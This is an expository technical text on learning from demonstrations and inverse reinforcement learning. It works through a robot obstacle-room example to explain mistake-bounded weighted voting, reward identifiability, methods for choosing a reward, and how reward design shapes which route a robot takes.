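In Joshi and colleagues' method, the learner answers questions one at a time. After each answer, it sees one correct answer from the demonstrator but never finds out whether its own was correct. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) points out that online learning methods typically rely on that feedback.

A simple approach discards every reward that rejects a demonstration and gives the answer that most of the remaining rewards accept. This majority rule makes at most |*R*| − 1 mistakes, where |*R*| is the number of rewards, and on some lists it makes nearly half that many. The improved algorithm replaces the plain vote with a weighted one:

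1. Every reward starts with a weight of 1.
2. The learner gives the answer whose supporters, the rewards that accept it, have the largest total weight.
3. After the demonstration, every reward that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to zero.
4. Every reward that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's answer doubles in weight. The others stay the same.

The table follows four candidate rewards in the obstacle room through two demonstrations, first left and then right.

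| Candidate reward | Routes it accepts | Starting weight | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any safe route | left, right, loop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep away from the vase | right, loop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest steps | left | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No sharp turns | loop | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the loop has a total weight of 3, and left and right have 2 each, so the robot takes the loop, which nobody demonstrated. The first demonstration rules out two rewards and doubles the weight of "fewest steps". Left now has the highest total, 3, so the robot goes left. The second demonstration rules out "fewest steps", and all three routes are acceptable under the one remaining reward. From then on, the robot takes whichever route its tie-breaking rule picks, because the demonstrations show which routes are acceptable but not which of them to prefer.

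The proof shows that the learner can safely double weights without knowing whether its answer was wrong. The learner chose the answer with the greatest support, so the rewards that accept only the demonstrated answer weigh no more in total than those that accept only the learner's. The first group's weights double and the second group's drop to zero, so the total weight never exceeds its starting value of |*R*|. The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After *M* mistakes its weight is 2^*M*, which cannot exceed |*R*|, so the learner makes at most log₂|*R*| mistakes. With a million candidate rewards, the limit is 19 mistakes, compared with 999,999 for the majority rule.

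To train on a fixed dataset of *m* demonstrations, the algorithm runs through it once and saves its policy at every step. At test time, it picks one of the saved policies at random for each question. With optimal demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by no more than

(16 log|*R*| + 12 log(2/δ)) / *m*.

For a million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.027. The bound for behaviour cloning with a million policies was 0.01, but a million rewards can accommodate far more demonstrators. The bound doesn't depend on the number of correct answers. When demonstrators make mistakes, a gentler update lowers weights without eliminating any reward, and the guarantee weakens towards a rate of 1/√*m*.

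### When hedging leads back to the mixture

The idea of keeping weights on possible rewards goes back to Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They treat imitation as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward to make the apprentice do as badly as possible compared with the expert. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps. In each round, their algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, compares it with the expert on every feature, and moves weight towards the features on which the apprentice does worst. The result is a mixture of policies. The apprentice draws one at the start of a run and follows it to the end.

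This mixture is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert, and it can do better if the designers know which features are good and which are bad. Suppose only steps and sharp turns matter, and fewer of each is better. The demonstrators average 6.8 steps and two sharp turns. Always going left takes 6 steps with the same two turns, so the apprentice can ignore the people who went right.

That improvement disappears when the features are steps and closeness to the vase. The robot has to go left in at least 60% of runs to match the demonstrators on steps, and in at most 60% to match them on closeness to the vase, so only their 60:40 mixture does both. A learner that doesn't know how the reward weighs the two features therefore has to reproduce that mixture to guarantee it does no worse than the demonstrators. For any particular reward, always taking one of the two routes is at least as good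 as the mixture, but choosing the right route requires knowing something about the reward.

This conflict disappears if the demonstrator is always optimal, because both routes must then earn the same return. The argument for committing therefore depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues think Syed and Schapire's analysis can be adapted to the problem they study, with a rate of 1/√*m*. Their method reaches 1/*m* when the demonstrator is optimal, and needs only one pass through the data.

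### What a second answer buys

Benchmarks for language models often use *pass@k*, in which the model gives *k* answers and only the best one counts. Joshi and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case by choosing each answer to satisfy rewards that the previous answers did not. With optimal demonstrations, the limit on mistakes falls to the logarithm of |*R*| to base *k* + 1. For a million rewards, allowing nine answers instead of one lowers the limit from 19 mistakes to 6.

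Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found that giving multiple answers helps more when the demonstrator may be bad. A learner that gives one answer can need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the demonstrator's expected reward. If the learner gives two or more answers, a number proportional to 1/ε is enough, however bad the demonstrator is.

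Their explanation also applies to the obstacle room. Suppose only one side is acceptable and demonstrators choose it 52% of the time. A robot that picks a side at random succeeds in 50% of runs. To get within one percentage point of the demonstrators, it must learn which side they choose slightly more often, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A robot that may propose both sides always includes the acceptable one, so it doesn't need to estimate which side is more common.

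To cover the general case, Chakraborty and Ma keep a weight for each combination of a reward and a threshold, such as "scores at least 0.7 under this reward". The learner picks its *k* answers greedily, so that together they reach as much weight as possible. It then multiplies a weight by 1 + *k*/4 if only the demonstrator reached it, and by 3/4 if only the learner did. Because the selection is greedy, the learner-only weights add up to at least *k* times the demonstrator-only weights, so the sum of all weights again never rises. With a million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed shortfall is at most 0.007 for two answers and 0.003 for ten. For the same numbers, Joshi and colleagues' bound for a single answer and an arbitrary demonstrator is 0.59, which is almost no guarantee.

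Answers beyond the second reduce the dependence on the size of the list from log|*R*| to log|*R*| / log *k*. Chakraborty and Ma show that this further gain can disappear if one policy must do well under every reward on the list at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

These results compare the best of the learner's answers with a single answer from the demonstrator, so they depend on having a way to pick the best one. A programmer can do this with good tests, but a robot can drive only one route, so it needs a reliable simulator or checker to choose it. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect checker for future work. Because the benefit comes entirely from giving different answers, the results support ignoring how often the demonstrator gives each answer, but not learning only one way to do the task.

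### A list that is wrong or too long

The logarithmic bound assumes that the true reward is on the list. If it isn't, but the closest reward on the list differs from it by at most *e* in any state, Syed and Schapire's guarantee loosens by 2*e*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and *e* = 0.01, that is 2 points out of a maximum return of 100.

Correct demonstrations alone can be an unreliable guide to correctness. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) treats each candidate as a rule that predicts the full set of correct answers to every question. It measures the learner's excess mistakes, meaning those beyond the number of questions on which the best rule gets this set wrong. If no rule is always right, this excess can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with only three rules. Telling the learner whether each of its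 answers was correct slows this growth to roughly the square root of the number of questions.

Pour and colleagues also object to how Joshi and colleagues measure success with imperfect demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues compare against the rule that accepts the most demonstrations, but such a rule may also accept many wrong answers. In the obstacle room, a rule that accepts every trajectory would fit any recordings perfectly, but it would also count driving into the obstacle as correct.

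The other difficulty is the length of the list. Pour and colleagues extend the theory to infinite lists that include the true rule, but nobody can run the weighted vote on a list that long. Implemented directly, Joshi and colleagues' algorithm stores and updates a separate weight for every reward. A reward function with only ten 32-bit parameters has 2³²⁰ settings, or about 10⁹⁶. The learner must also find the answer with the most support among all possible answers, which for a language model means all possible texts. Syed and Schapire avoid storing a weight for every reward by keeping one per feature, but their method solves a complete planning problem in every round and needs someone to choose the features.

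Joshi and colleagues suggest using a transformer that scores answers as the reward class, with some approximation to the vote. They don't know whether this would beat ordinary fine-tuning, or how to use pretraining, which produces a policy rather than a set of rewards. Their work makes a strong argument that copying the demonstrator's distribution is unnecessary, but it doesn't yet offer a practical alternative for training language models.

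### When the chosen route is blocked

If a policy has learned only the left route, it has no alternative when a trolley blocks that route. Datres and colleagues raise the same problem for robot arms. Keeping only the elbow-up solutions removes the elbow-down ones, which the arm may need when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the elbow-up ones.

Joshi and colleagues' learner is less vulnerable because it commits to an answer rather than to a habitual route. If the description of the room includes the trolley and the surviving rewards penalize collisions, the robot goes right instead of left. This works only if the robot can evaluate candidate routes in the new room and sees the trolley before it sets off.

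A robot can also commit to one solution per run and still use others in later runs. Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, groups demonstrations into modes by the path of the robot's hand and trains a network to recognise where the modes split. At the first split, if the choice is still open, the policy picks a mode at random and keeps it until the end of the run. In a simulated kitchen, where people had done four subtasks in many different orders, this policy completed all four in 45.2% of runs, compared with 29.3% for a similar policy that chose again at every step. Four earlier versions of Yang's design had each done worse than that comparison policy on at least one new task.

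The chosen mode is an explicit input, so a person or planner that detects the trolley can switch modes without retraining. When Yang set the mode by hand in the kitchen, the robot started with the matching subtask in 95% of its successful runs. But the success rate ranged from 7% to 84% depending on the mode, so a robot forced off its usual route may perform the alternative badly. The method also needs plenty of data. On a simpler obstacle task, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations instead of 400 committed to a mode in only 2% of runs.

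## Inferring the reward behind the demonstrations

Suppose someone moves a bookcase in the obstacle room, so that the right route now takes 7 steps instead of 8. The left route still takes 6 steps and passes the vase. The demonstrators might now go right more often, but the recordings show only what they did in the old room. A policy that copies those recordings has no basis to change its 60:40 split. If the robot had the relative weights of taking a step and passing the vase, it could work out the better route.

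Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that knowledge from the demonstrations, so that the robot can use it to plan in the new situation. But the same behaviour can have several explanations, which may imply different actions in the new situation. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a driver who is going very fast. The driver may enjoy speed or may be late, and only the first explanation predicts fast driving on a day with time to spare.

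### The set of rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a demonstrator's observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. Later work calls this set the *feasible reward set*.

In the obstacle room, let *c* be the cost of a step, *v* the penalty for passing the vase and *t* the cost of a sharp turn. The left route has a return of −6*c* − *v* − 2*t*, the right route −8*c* − 2*t* and the loop −10*c*. People took both the left and right routes, so if they all behaved optimally, the two returns are equal and *v* = 2*c*. The loop cannot have a higher return, so *t* is at most *c*. Every reward that meets these two conditions fits the recordings. One of them sets all three costs to zero, which makes every route optimal. Recording more people in the same room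 would not rule out any of these rewards.

Membership in the feasible set is all or nothing, which is awkward when demonstrators are imperfect. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) instead measure how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. With *c* = 1, *v* = 1 and no penalty for turns, the demonstrators average −7.4 and the best route earns −7, a shortfall of 0.4. With *v* = 0, the shortfall is 0.8. The paper also proves that learning the whole feasible set becomes impractical when there are very many states, even if the environment has a simple linear structure. With that structure, the amount of data needed to estimate a given reward's shortfall depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

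### Demonstrators who sometimes choose the worse route

If we assume the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the numbers 60 and 40 don't help us infer the reward, because any split between two equally good routes is optimal. A common alternative is to assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the demonstrator chooses better options more often but not always. The probability of a route is proportional to exp(return / *T*), where *T* measures the demonstrator's randomness. The demonstrator nearly always picks the best route when *T* is close to zero and chooses almost uniformly when *T* is very large.

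Suppose the demonstrators considered only left and right. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

exp((2*c* − *v*) / *T*) = 60/40,

and taking logarithms gives

2*c* − *v* = 0.405*T*.

This is one equation in three unknowns. The cost of turns has dropped out altogether, because both routes have two sharp turns. Even if *T* is known to be 1, very different rewards fit:

| Reward | Share going left in the old room | Left return minus right return in the new room | Better route in the new room |
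|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.2025, *v* = 0 | 60% | +0.2025 | left |
| *c* = 1.2025, *v* = 2 | 60% | −0.7975 | right |

Under the first reward, the demonstrators don't care about the vase, and 40% of them go the long way because two extra steps hardly matter. Under the second, they care a lot about both the steps and the vase, but the two concerns nearly cancel out. No number of recordings from the old room could distinguish these explanations if the demonstrators only ever chose between those two routes.

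What the minority route implies about the reward also depends on how we model the demonstrators. If they are optimal, left and right are equally good. If they are Boltzmann-rational, left is slightly better and going right is a mistake, so a robot that plans with either reward in the table always goes left in the old room. The robot treats the demonstrations as evidence of what people want, but it doesn't reproduce their mix of routes.

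### Changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which changes to a reward leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same. The results assume unlimited data, so more recordings of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity about the reward.

The simplest change is *positive scaling*. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes how a Boltzmann demonstrator behaves unless *T*, which controls the demonstrator's randomness, doubles too. If we don't know *T*, we therefore can't detect scaling from the demonstrations.

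*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and changes the reward for each move to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is zero once the task has ended. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 3 beside the vase and 0 everywhere else. The robot now earns 3 for approaching the vase and loses 3 for moving away. The two amounts cancel on every complete route, so its choices stay the same. Anyone who read the learned reward move by move might still conclude that the demonstrators liked being near vases. In general, shaping changes the return of every route from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(start), because all the intermediate potentials cancel.

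The two rewards in the table differ by this kind of shaping. To get from the first to the second, Φ is set to the number of steps left, plus 2 if the vase is still ahead. At the start this gives 6 + 2 = 8 by the left route and 8 by the right, so the potential is consistent. In the new room, Φ at the start would have to be 8 by one route and 7 by the other, which is impossible. Shaping never changes the optimal policy in any environment. The problem arises when a learner infers a rule of "so much per step and so much for the vase" in one room and applies it in another, where the two versions are no longer equivalent.

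The third change matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. Skalse and colleagues call it *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a step on damp floor makes the robot slip 10% of the time. A reward of −1 for every such step has the same average as a reward of 0 for a normal step and −10 for a slip. The demonstrator would behave the same way under either reward, so we can't infer from its behaviour which one it has. On a wetter floor, where the robot slips half the time, the first reward still averages −1 and the second averages −5.

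If a Boltzmann demonstrator's *T* is known and the learner sees the full policy, shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that the learner cannot detect. The same holds for a demonstrator who maximises *causal entropy*, a related model in which the demonstrator earns reward while keeping their actions as random as possible.

An optimal demonstrator leaves much more open. The learner can choose any function Ψ as the value of each state, and a new reward has the same optimal actions as the old one if

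average of [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(current state),

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. Every other action can fall short by any amount. An optimal demonstrator who never takes the loop therefore shows that the loop is worse, but it could be worse by 0.01 or by 1,000. A noisy demonstrator would reveal the size of the difference through how often they took it. This version of the result also needs an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action at least sometimes. Otherwise the loop might be just as good as the routes people took.

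Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs a good policy in the original environment, but it can matter when the learned reward is used in a new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if redistribution doesn't affect the data, then wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value. This result requires a reward that can vary with an action's outcome, because redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action. But restricting the reward this way assumes something about what people care about, and the assumption fails for a person who minds slipping but doesn't mind walking on damp floor.

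### Rules for choosing one reward

A robot in the new room has to choose a path, so most methods add a rule for picking a single reward. Four such rules give the following results in the obstacle room, with no penalty for turns and *T* = 1 for the noisy models.

| Rule | Reward it produces | Route in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, with *c* at most 1 | *c* = 1, *v* = 2 | right |
| Maximum entropy, fitted by gradient ascent from zero | *c* = 0.162, *v* = −0.081 | left |
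| Bayesian average, with equal prior odds on the two rewards from the earlier table | *c* = 0.7025, *v* = 1 | right |
| Centroid for a Boltzmann demonstrator | 0 for turning left at the fork, −0.405 for turning right | left |

Ng and Russell suggested *maximum margin*, which picks the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from worse ones. This rules out the reward of zero everywhere. In the obstacle room, the demonstrated routes score 2*c* − 2*t* higher than the loop, so the rule sets *c* to its upper limit. This amounts to assuming that whatever people didn't do was as bad as possible. Because the loop has no sharp turns, the rule also sets *t* to its lower limit. If *t* may be negative, this would mean that the demonstrators enjoy sharp turns.

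*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) requires the robot's behaviour to match the demonstrations' average on each chosen feature, here 6.8 steps and 0.6 passes of the vase per run, and otherwise to be as random as possible. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the most non-committal reward consistent with the data. When actions have predictable outcomes, each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, as in the Boltzmann model with *T* = 1.

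This principle determines the distribution over routes, but not necessarily the reward. Every reward on the line 2*c* − *v* = 0.405 gives the same 60:40 split. Lazzati and Metelli point out that when several rewards fit equally well, the one a maximum entropy method returns depends on the optimisation algorithm. Starting from zero, gradient ascent raises *c* twice as fast as it lowers *v*, because the routes differ by two steps and one vase. It stops at a reward with a small bonus for passing the vase. Nothing in the recordings supports that bonus, and a different starting point would lead to a different reward.

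Bayesian inference begins with a *prior*, a probability for each reward before any data arrive, and multiplies it by how likely each reward makes the demonstrations. Rewards that fit equally well keep their original odds relative to each other. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a robot should plan with the average of the possible rewards to minimize the return it loses on average. Unlike averaging actions, this can't by itself produce a path through the obstacle, since the robot still chooses among real routes. But its choice in the new room depends entirely on the prior, and it goes left only if the first of the two rewards started with a probability above about 80%.

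The usual prior makes all rewards in a fixed range equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can still make some policies more likely than others before anyone has demonstrated anything. For instance, if *c* and *v* are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, left is the better route in the old room 75% of the time.

They reshape the range so that every policy the demonstrator might show gets an equal share, then take the average, or *centroid*, of the rewards that fit. For an optimal demonstrator who always does the same thing in a given state, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives. In states the demonstrator never visited, every action gets the same intermediate value. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of the ratio between the action's probability and that of the most common action. If the model of the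 demonstrator is right, planning with the centroid gives a truly optimal policy in the original environment.

In a new environment, these rewards favour repeating what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10-by-10 grid by reversing the arrow actions, so that the "right" action moved the agent left. The resulting policies tried to replay the demonstrated actions, much like a policy designed to mimic the demonstrator. The reward for turning left at the fork likewise stays the same when the right route gets shorter. The rule that adds the least information about the reward therefore comes close to copying the demonstrator, which weakens the argument that an inferred reward transfers better than a policy. Inferred rewards transfer largely because of added assumptions, such as that people care only about steps and vases.

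A cautious robot could instead minimise the worst-case error over all the rewards that fit. In work on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli return to the fast driver, now doing 100 km/h where the limit is 50. When the driver isn't late, one reward predicts 100 km/h and the other predicts 50. Predicting 75 km/h gives the smallest worst-case error, although neither reward predicts that speed. The most robust choice can therefore be a reward that the data have already ruled out. Averaging is suitable for predicting speed, but a robot that averaged the left and right paths would hit the obstacle.

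### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Each of these rules assumes a model of how people turn preferences into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no such model will ever be fully accurate. Standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, but behavioural research finds that both assumptions are often wrong. Skalse and Abate think these errors matter a great deal when the aim is to learn what someone wants, but less when the inferred reward is only a tool for imitation.

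In the obstacle room, the inferred reward depends on which options we assume the demonstrators considered. So far, the noisy demonstrators chose only between left and right. If they also considered the loop and all rejected it, that is evidence that steps carry a penalty. Maximum likelihood then raises *c* without limit, with *v* = 2*c* − 0.405, and the robot goes right instead of left in the new room. The recordings don't show whether the demonstrators considered the loop. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who show that a mistake about the available options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

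If the 60:40 split comes from pooling hurried demonstrators with nervous ones, the inferred reward reflects a weak preference for the left route that none of them has. If demonstrators actually go right because of a wet floor that the robot can't see, the inferred penalty for vases may include the danger of slipping. The robot would then avoid vases even in rooms with dry floors.

Learning the model of the demonstrator from the same data doesn't solve this. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which show that learners that infer the reward and the model together and prefer simple combinations always have degenerate solutions available. For example, someone who wants to reach the goal and plans well behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid it and always chooses the worst plan.

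### Data that narrow the set

Watching the same people in a second room helps if that room has a different trade-off. Suppose they go left in 31% of runs there. This gives a second equation, *c* − *v* = −0.80*T*, and together the two equations give *c* ≈ 1.2*T* and *v* ≈ 2*T*, leaving only the scale unknown. A room twice as long, with two vases on the left, would not have helped, because it would only repeat the first equation.

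In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward into a known part for each task and an unknown part that a person brings to every task. For example, the known reward for parallel parking might omit the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars. They show that one task can never identify the unknown part. But if the learner may choose the tasks and the person responds optimally, the learner can find the unknown part to within ε, up to a constant added to every state, after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε).

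The method is a binary search. In the obstacle room, the learner could offer a bonus for passing the vase and see whether the person accepts it. Each answer halves the range of possible penalties, so ten demonstrations would narrow a range of 0 to 4 to a width of less than 0.004. The method does this for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

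The learner can't usually choose its tasks so freely. If they arrive in an arbitrary order, and the person demonstrates only when the robot has done noticeably badly, Amin and colleagues limit the number of such mistakes to

2*d*(*d* + 1) log(4√*d* / ε),

where *d* is the number of features and ε the loss the person tolerates, on a normalised scale. For two features and ε = 0.1, that is 48 mistakes. The robot may never learn the reward exactly, since every task might be the same. In that case, though, it can copy the first demonstration from then on.

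In *comparisons*, a person says which of two trajectories is better. Both can be successes, so comparisons are useful when demonstrations show only good behaviour. In the usual model, the probability of preferring one trajectory is its exp(return / *T*) divided by the sum of that quantity for both trajectories. Comparing left with right in the old room would only reproduce the 60:40 split. Comparing right with the loop would separate the two rewards in the first table of this example. If turns again carry no penalty and *T* = 1, 40% of answers would favour the loop under the first reward and 8% under the second.

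Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectories determine the reward of every possible move, if *T* is known. Comparing only complete trajectories leaves some shaping undetected. Comparisons from people who never make mistakes are less informative. These people would always prefer right to the loop under both rewards, so their answers show which route is better but not by how much. The first result therefore depends on people's errors following the assumed formula, which real errors may not do.

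Bad demonstrations can also help if someone can judge how bad they are. The definition from Lazzati and colleagues allows a demonstrator whose return falls short of the best by an amount between known limits. Suppose one person takes the loop and an observer judges that its return is at least 2 below the best. Together with the noisy 60:40 split at *T* = 1, this means *c* is at least 0.80 and *v* is at least 1.19. These bounds rule out the reward with no vase penalty, and under every remaining reward the robot goes right in the new room.

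Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use only upper limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They keep the set of rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their stated limit, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. They prove that the set can narrow toward the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

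They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about a single, different portal and walked past the rest. Maximum entropy pools all the data, and most demonstrators ignore any given portal, so it tends to learn that walking is better. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly optimal policy's return under that reward fell below the best possible return, so zero is ideal.

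| Demonstrators | Number | Maximum entropy | Common feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.564 | 0.389 |
| Each knows one different portal | 20 | 0.550 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.594 | 0.428 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 20 | 0.330 | 0.002 |

In a second experiment, a small language model learned to evaluate answers to arithmetic problems from up to five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five calculation tools. Averaged across different numbers of demonstrators, Kim and colleagues' method ranked a perfect answer above one with at most one wrong tool call 70% of the time. Maximum entropy did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These are favourable tests, since the demonstrators' gaps in knowledge complemented each other neatly. Kim and colleagues' method also needs a limit on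 how bad each demonstrator is. If this limit is unknown, they suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while monitoring performance.

### Fitting the data and fitting the task

A reward can explain every demonstration and still misrepresent what counts as success. Suppose the robot could cross the old room in 5 steps by pushing through the obstacle, at an extra penalty *k*. With *c* = 1, *v* = 2 and no penalty for turns, left and right each earn −8, the loop earns −10 and pushing through earns −5 − *k*. If *k* = 4, pushing through earns −9. The demonstrated routes still score highest, so the reward fits the data, but it ranks the collision above the loop. If trolleys blocked both usual routes, a robot with this reward would drive into the obstacle instead of taking the safe loop.

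Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the first property *data alignment* and distinguish it from *task alignment*. They define a task as specifying which policies are acceptable and how policies rank against each other. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. In the example, task alignment requires *k* > 5, but the demonstrations require only *k* ≥ 3 because nobody demonstrated the loop.

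Their method, PAGAR, avoids relying on the single reward that fits best. It considers all rewards under which the demonstrator is close to optimal and looks for a policy that does acceptably under every one of them. The measure is *regret*, the difference between the best possible return under a reward and the return the policy actually earns. Training alternates between three steps:

1. An "antagonist" policy learns to earn as much as possible under the current reward.
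2. The "protagonist", the policy the robot will use, learns to reduce its regret compared with the antagonist.
3. A search changes the reward to make the protagonist's regret as large as possible, with a penalty if the reward stops fitting the demonstrations.

With the two rewards from the Boltzmann example as candidates, always going left in the new room has a worst-case regret of 0.80, and always going right has a worst-case regret of 0.20. Going left in 20% of runs and right in the rest lowers the worst-case regret to 0.16. Guarding against every reward can therefore lead to a mixture of routes, as with Syed and Schapire's apprentice.

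Zhou and Li tested PAGAR on small mazes where the robot sees only its immediate surroundings and scores only by reaching the target. PAGAR learned good policies with less practice than the methods it built on, whether it had ten demonstrations or only one. They also recorded ten demonstrations in one maze and trained policies in three others with different layouts, where PAGAR also did better than the alternatives. The gains were smaller on simulated walking robots trained from stored data. The score rose from 81 to 93 on one robot and from 113 to 121 on another, and stayed at 108 on a third.

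The maze results are the most relevant, because they test success in rooms that nobody demonstrated. The policies improved, but this doesn't show that the candidate rewards ranked safe and unsafe behaviour correctly. PAGAR's guarantees require at least one task-aligned reward among the candidates and a policy with low regret under all of them. The demonstrations can't confirm that any candidate is task-aligned, so Zhou and Li treat the cut-off for a close enough fit as a setting to tune by the learned policy's performance.

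## How the terms of a reward select a trajectory

Nobody in the obstacle room drove the gentle loop, so a policy that copies the recordings won't drive it either. But if the designers dislike sharp turns, the loop may be the best of the three routes. They can get it by expressing this preference as a reward and having an optimiser search for the policy with the highest expected return. This needs no demonstrations, and if someone later moves a bookcase, the robot can rerun the search with the same reward.

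Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, cite the *reward hypothesis* from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. They add that the hypothesis does not help designers write the reward in practice. In the obstacle room, the designers have to assign numbers to a step, a sharp turn and a close pass by a vase, and those numbers determine which safe route the robot takes.

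### Adding one term at a time

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal. The table shows each route's return under different rewards. Each of the last two rows adds a penalty to the reward in the row above.

| Reward | Left | Right | Loop | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the goal | 10 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 10 at the goal, discounted by 0.9 per step | 5.31 | 4.30 | 3.49 | left |
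| 10 at the goal, −0.1 per step | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.0 | left |
| The same, and −0.5 for passing the vase | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.0 | right |
| The same, and −0.2 per sharp turn | 8.5 | 8.8 | 9.0 | loop |

All three routes succeed in every row, so the extra terms only change which route ranks highest. With only the step penalty added, the left route ranks highest because it is the shortest. The right route moves above it once the vase penalty exceeds 0.2, the total penalty for the right route's two extra steps. The loop then moves above the right route once the penalty for each sharp turn exceeds the penalty for a step. If the last reward is the true one, every demonstrator could have taken a better route.

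Discounting also favours short routes, because it multiplies a reward received after *n* steps by 0.9ⁿ. A milder discount of 0.99 gives returns of 9.41, 9.23 and 9.04, almost the same as those under the step cost of 0.1. The strength of the discount matters when the reward has other terms. With a discount of 0.9 and no step cost, a vase penalty of 0.5 in the third step lowers the left route's return only to 4.95, still above the right route's 4.30. The penalty would have to exceed 1.39 for the robot to go right. Designers who treat the discount factor as a technical setting could therefore cancel out a penalty they care about.

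For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues treat the reward and the discount factor as a pair, which ranks trajectories from the same start by their returns and ranks policies that behave randomly by their expected returns. In their driving example, the return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% averages 4, so it ranks above a car that always stays parked. Designers who want the parked car to rank higher need a crash penalty larger than 90.

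The size of the goal reward affects whether the robot should set off at all, but without a discount it doesn't affect how the three routes rank. Under the last reward in the table, the penalties add up to 1.5 on the left route, 1.2 on the right and 1.0 on the loop. If standing still has no penalty and the goal is worth less than 1 point, the best policy is not to move.

### Bonuses that leave the ranking alone

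A reward given only at the goal provides a learner with no guidance until it first gets there, so designers often add a bonus for progress. Suppose the robot starts 5 m from the goal, earns a point for every metre it gets closer and loses a point for every metre it moves away. The gains and losses add up to 5 points by the time it arrives, whatever detours it makes. The bonus therefore adds 5 points to each return in the last row, giving 13.5, 13.8 and 14.0, and the loop still has the highest return.

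This bonus is potential-based shaping, with the potential Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal. The same kind of shaping also limits what a learner can infer from demonstrations. It leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks without a time limit, it also preserves the whole ranking if and only if the trajectories being compared share the same distribution of starting states. A run that starts 5 m from the goal gains 5 points from the bonus, while one that starts 2 m away gains 2, so comparing their shaped returns would be misleading.

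Another common way to guide a learner is to penalize it at every step for the distance that remains, and this does change the ranking. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per metre and each route closes the 5 m evenly. The distance penalties total 1.25 on the left, 1.75 on the right and 2.25 on the loop, because a longer route has more steps. The returns are then 7.25, 7.05 and 6.75, so the left route ranks first. The designers meant only to help the robot find the goal, but the distance penalty overrides their penalties for the vase and the turns.

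### What people minimise when they reach

A person's hand could follow infinitely many paths to a glass, yet people's movements are very regular, as Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara (2026) note in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*. The hand usually travels in a roughly straight line, and its speed follows a bell-shaped curve. One explanation is that people minimise some cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Researchers have tested this by calculating which path minimises each candidate cost.

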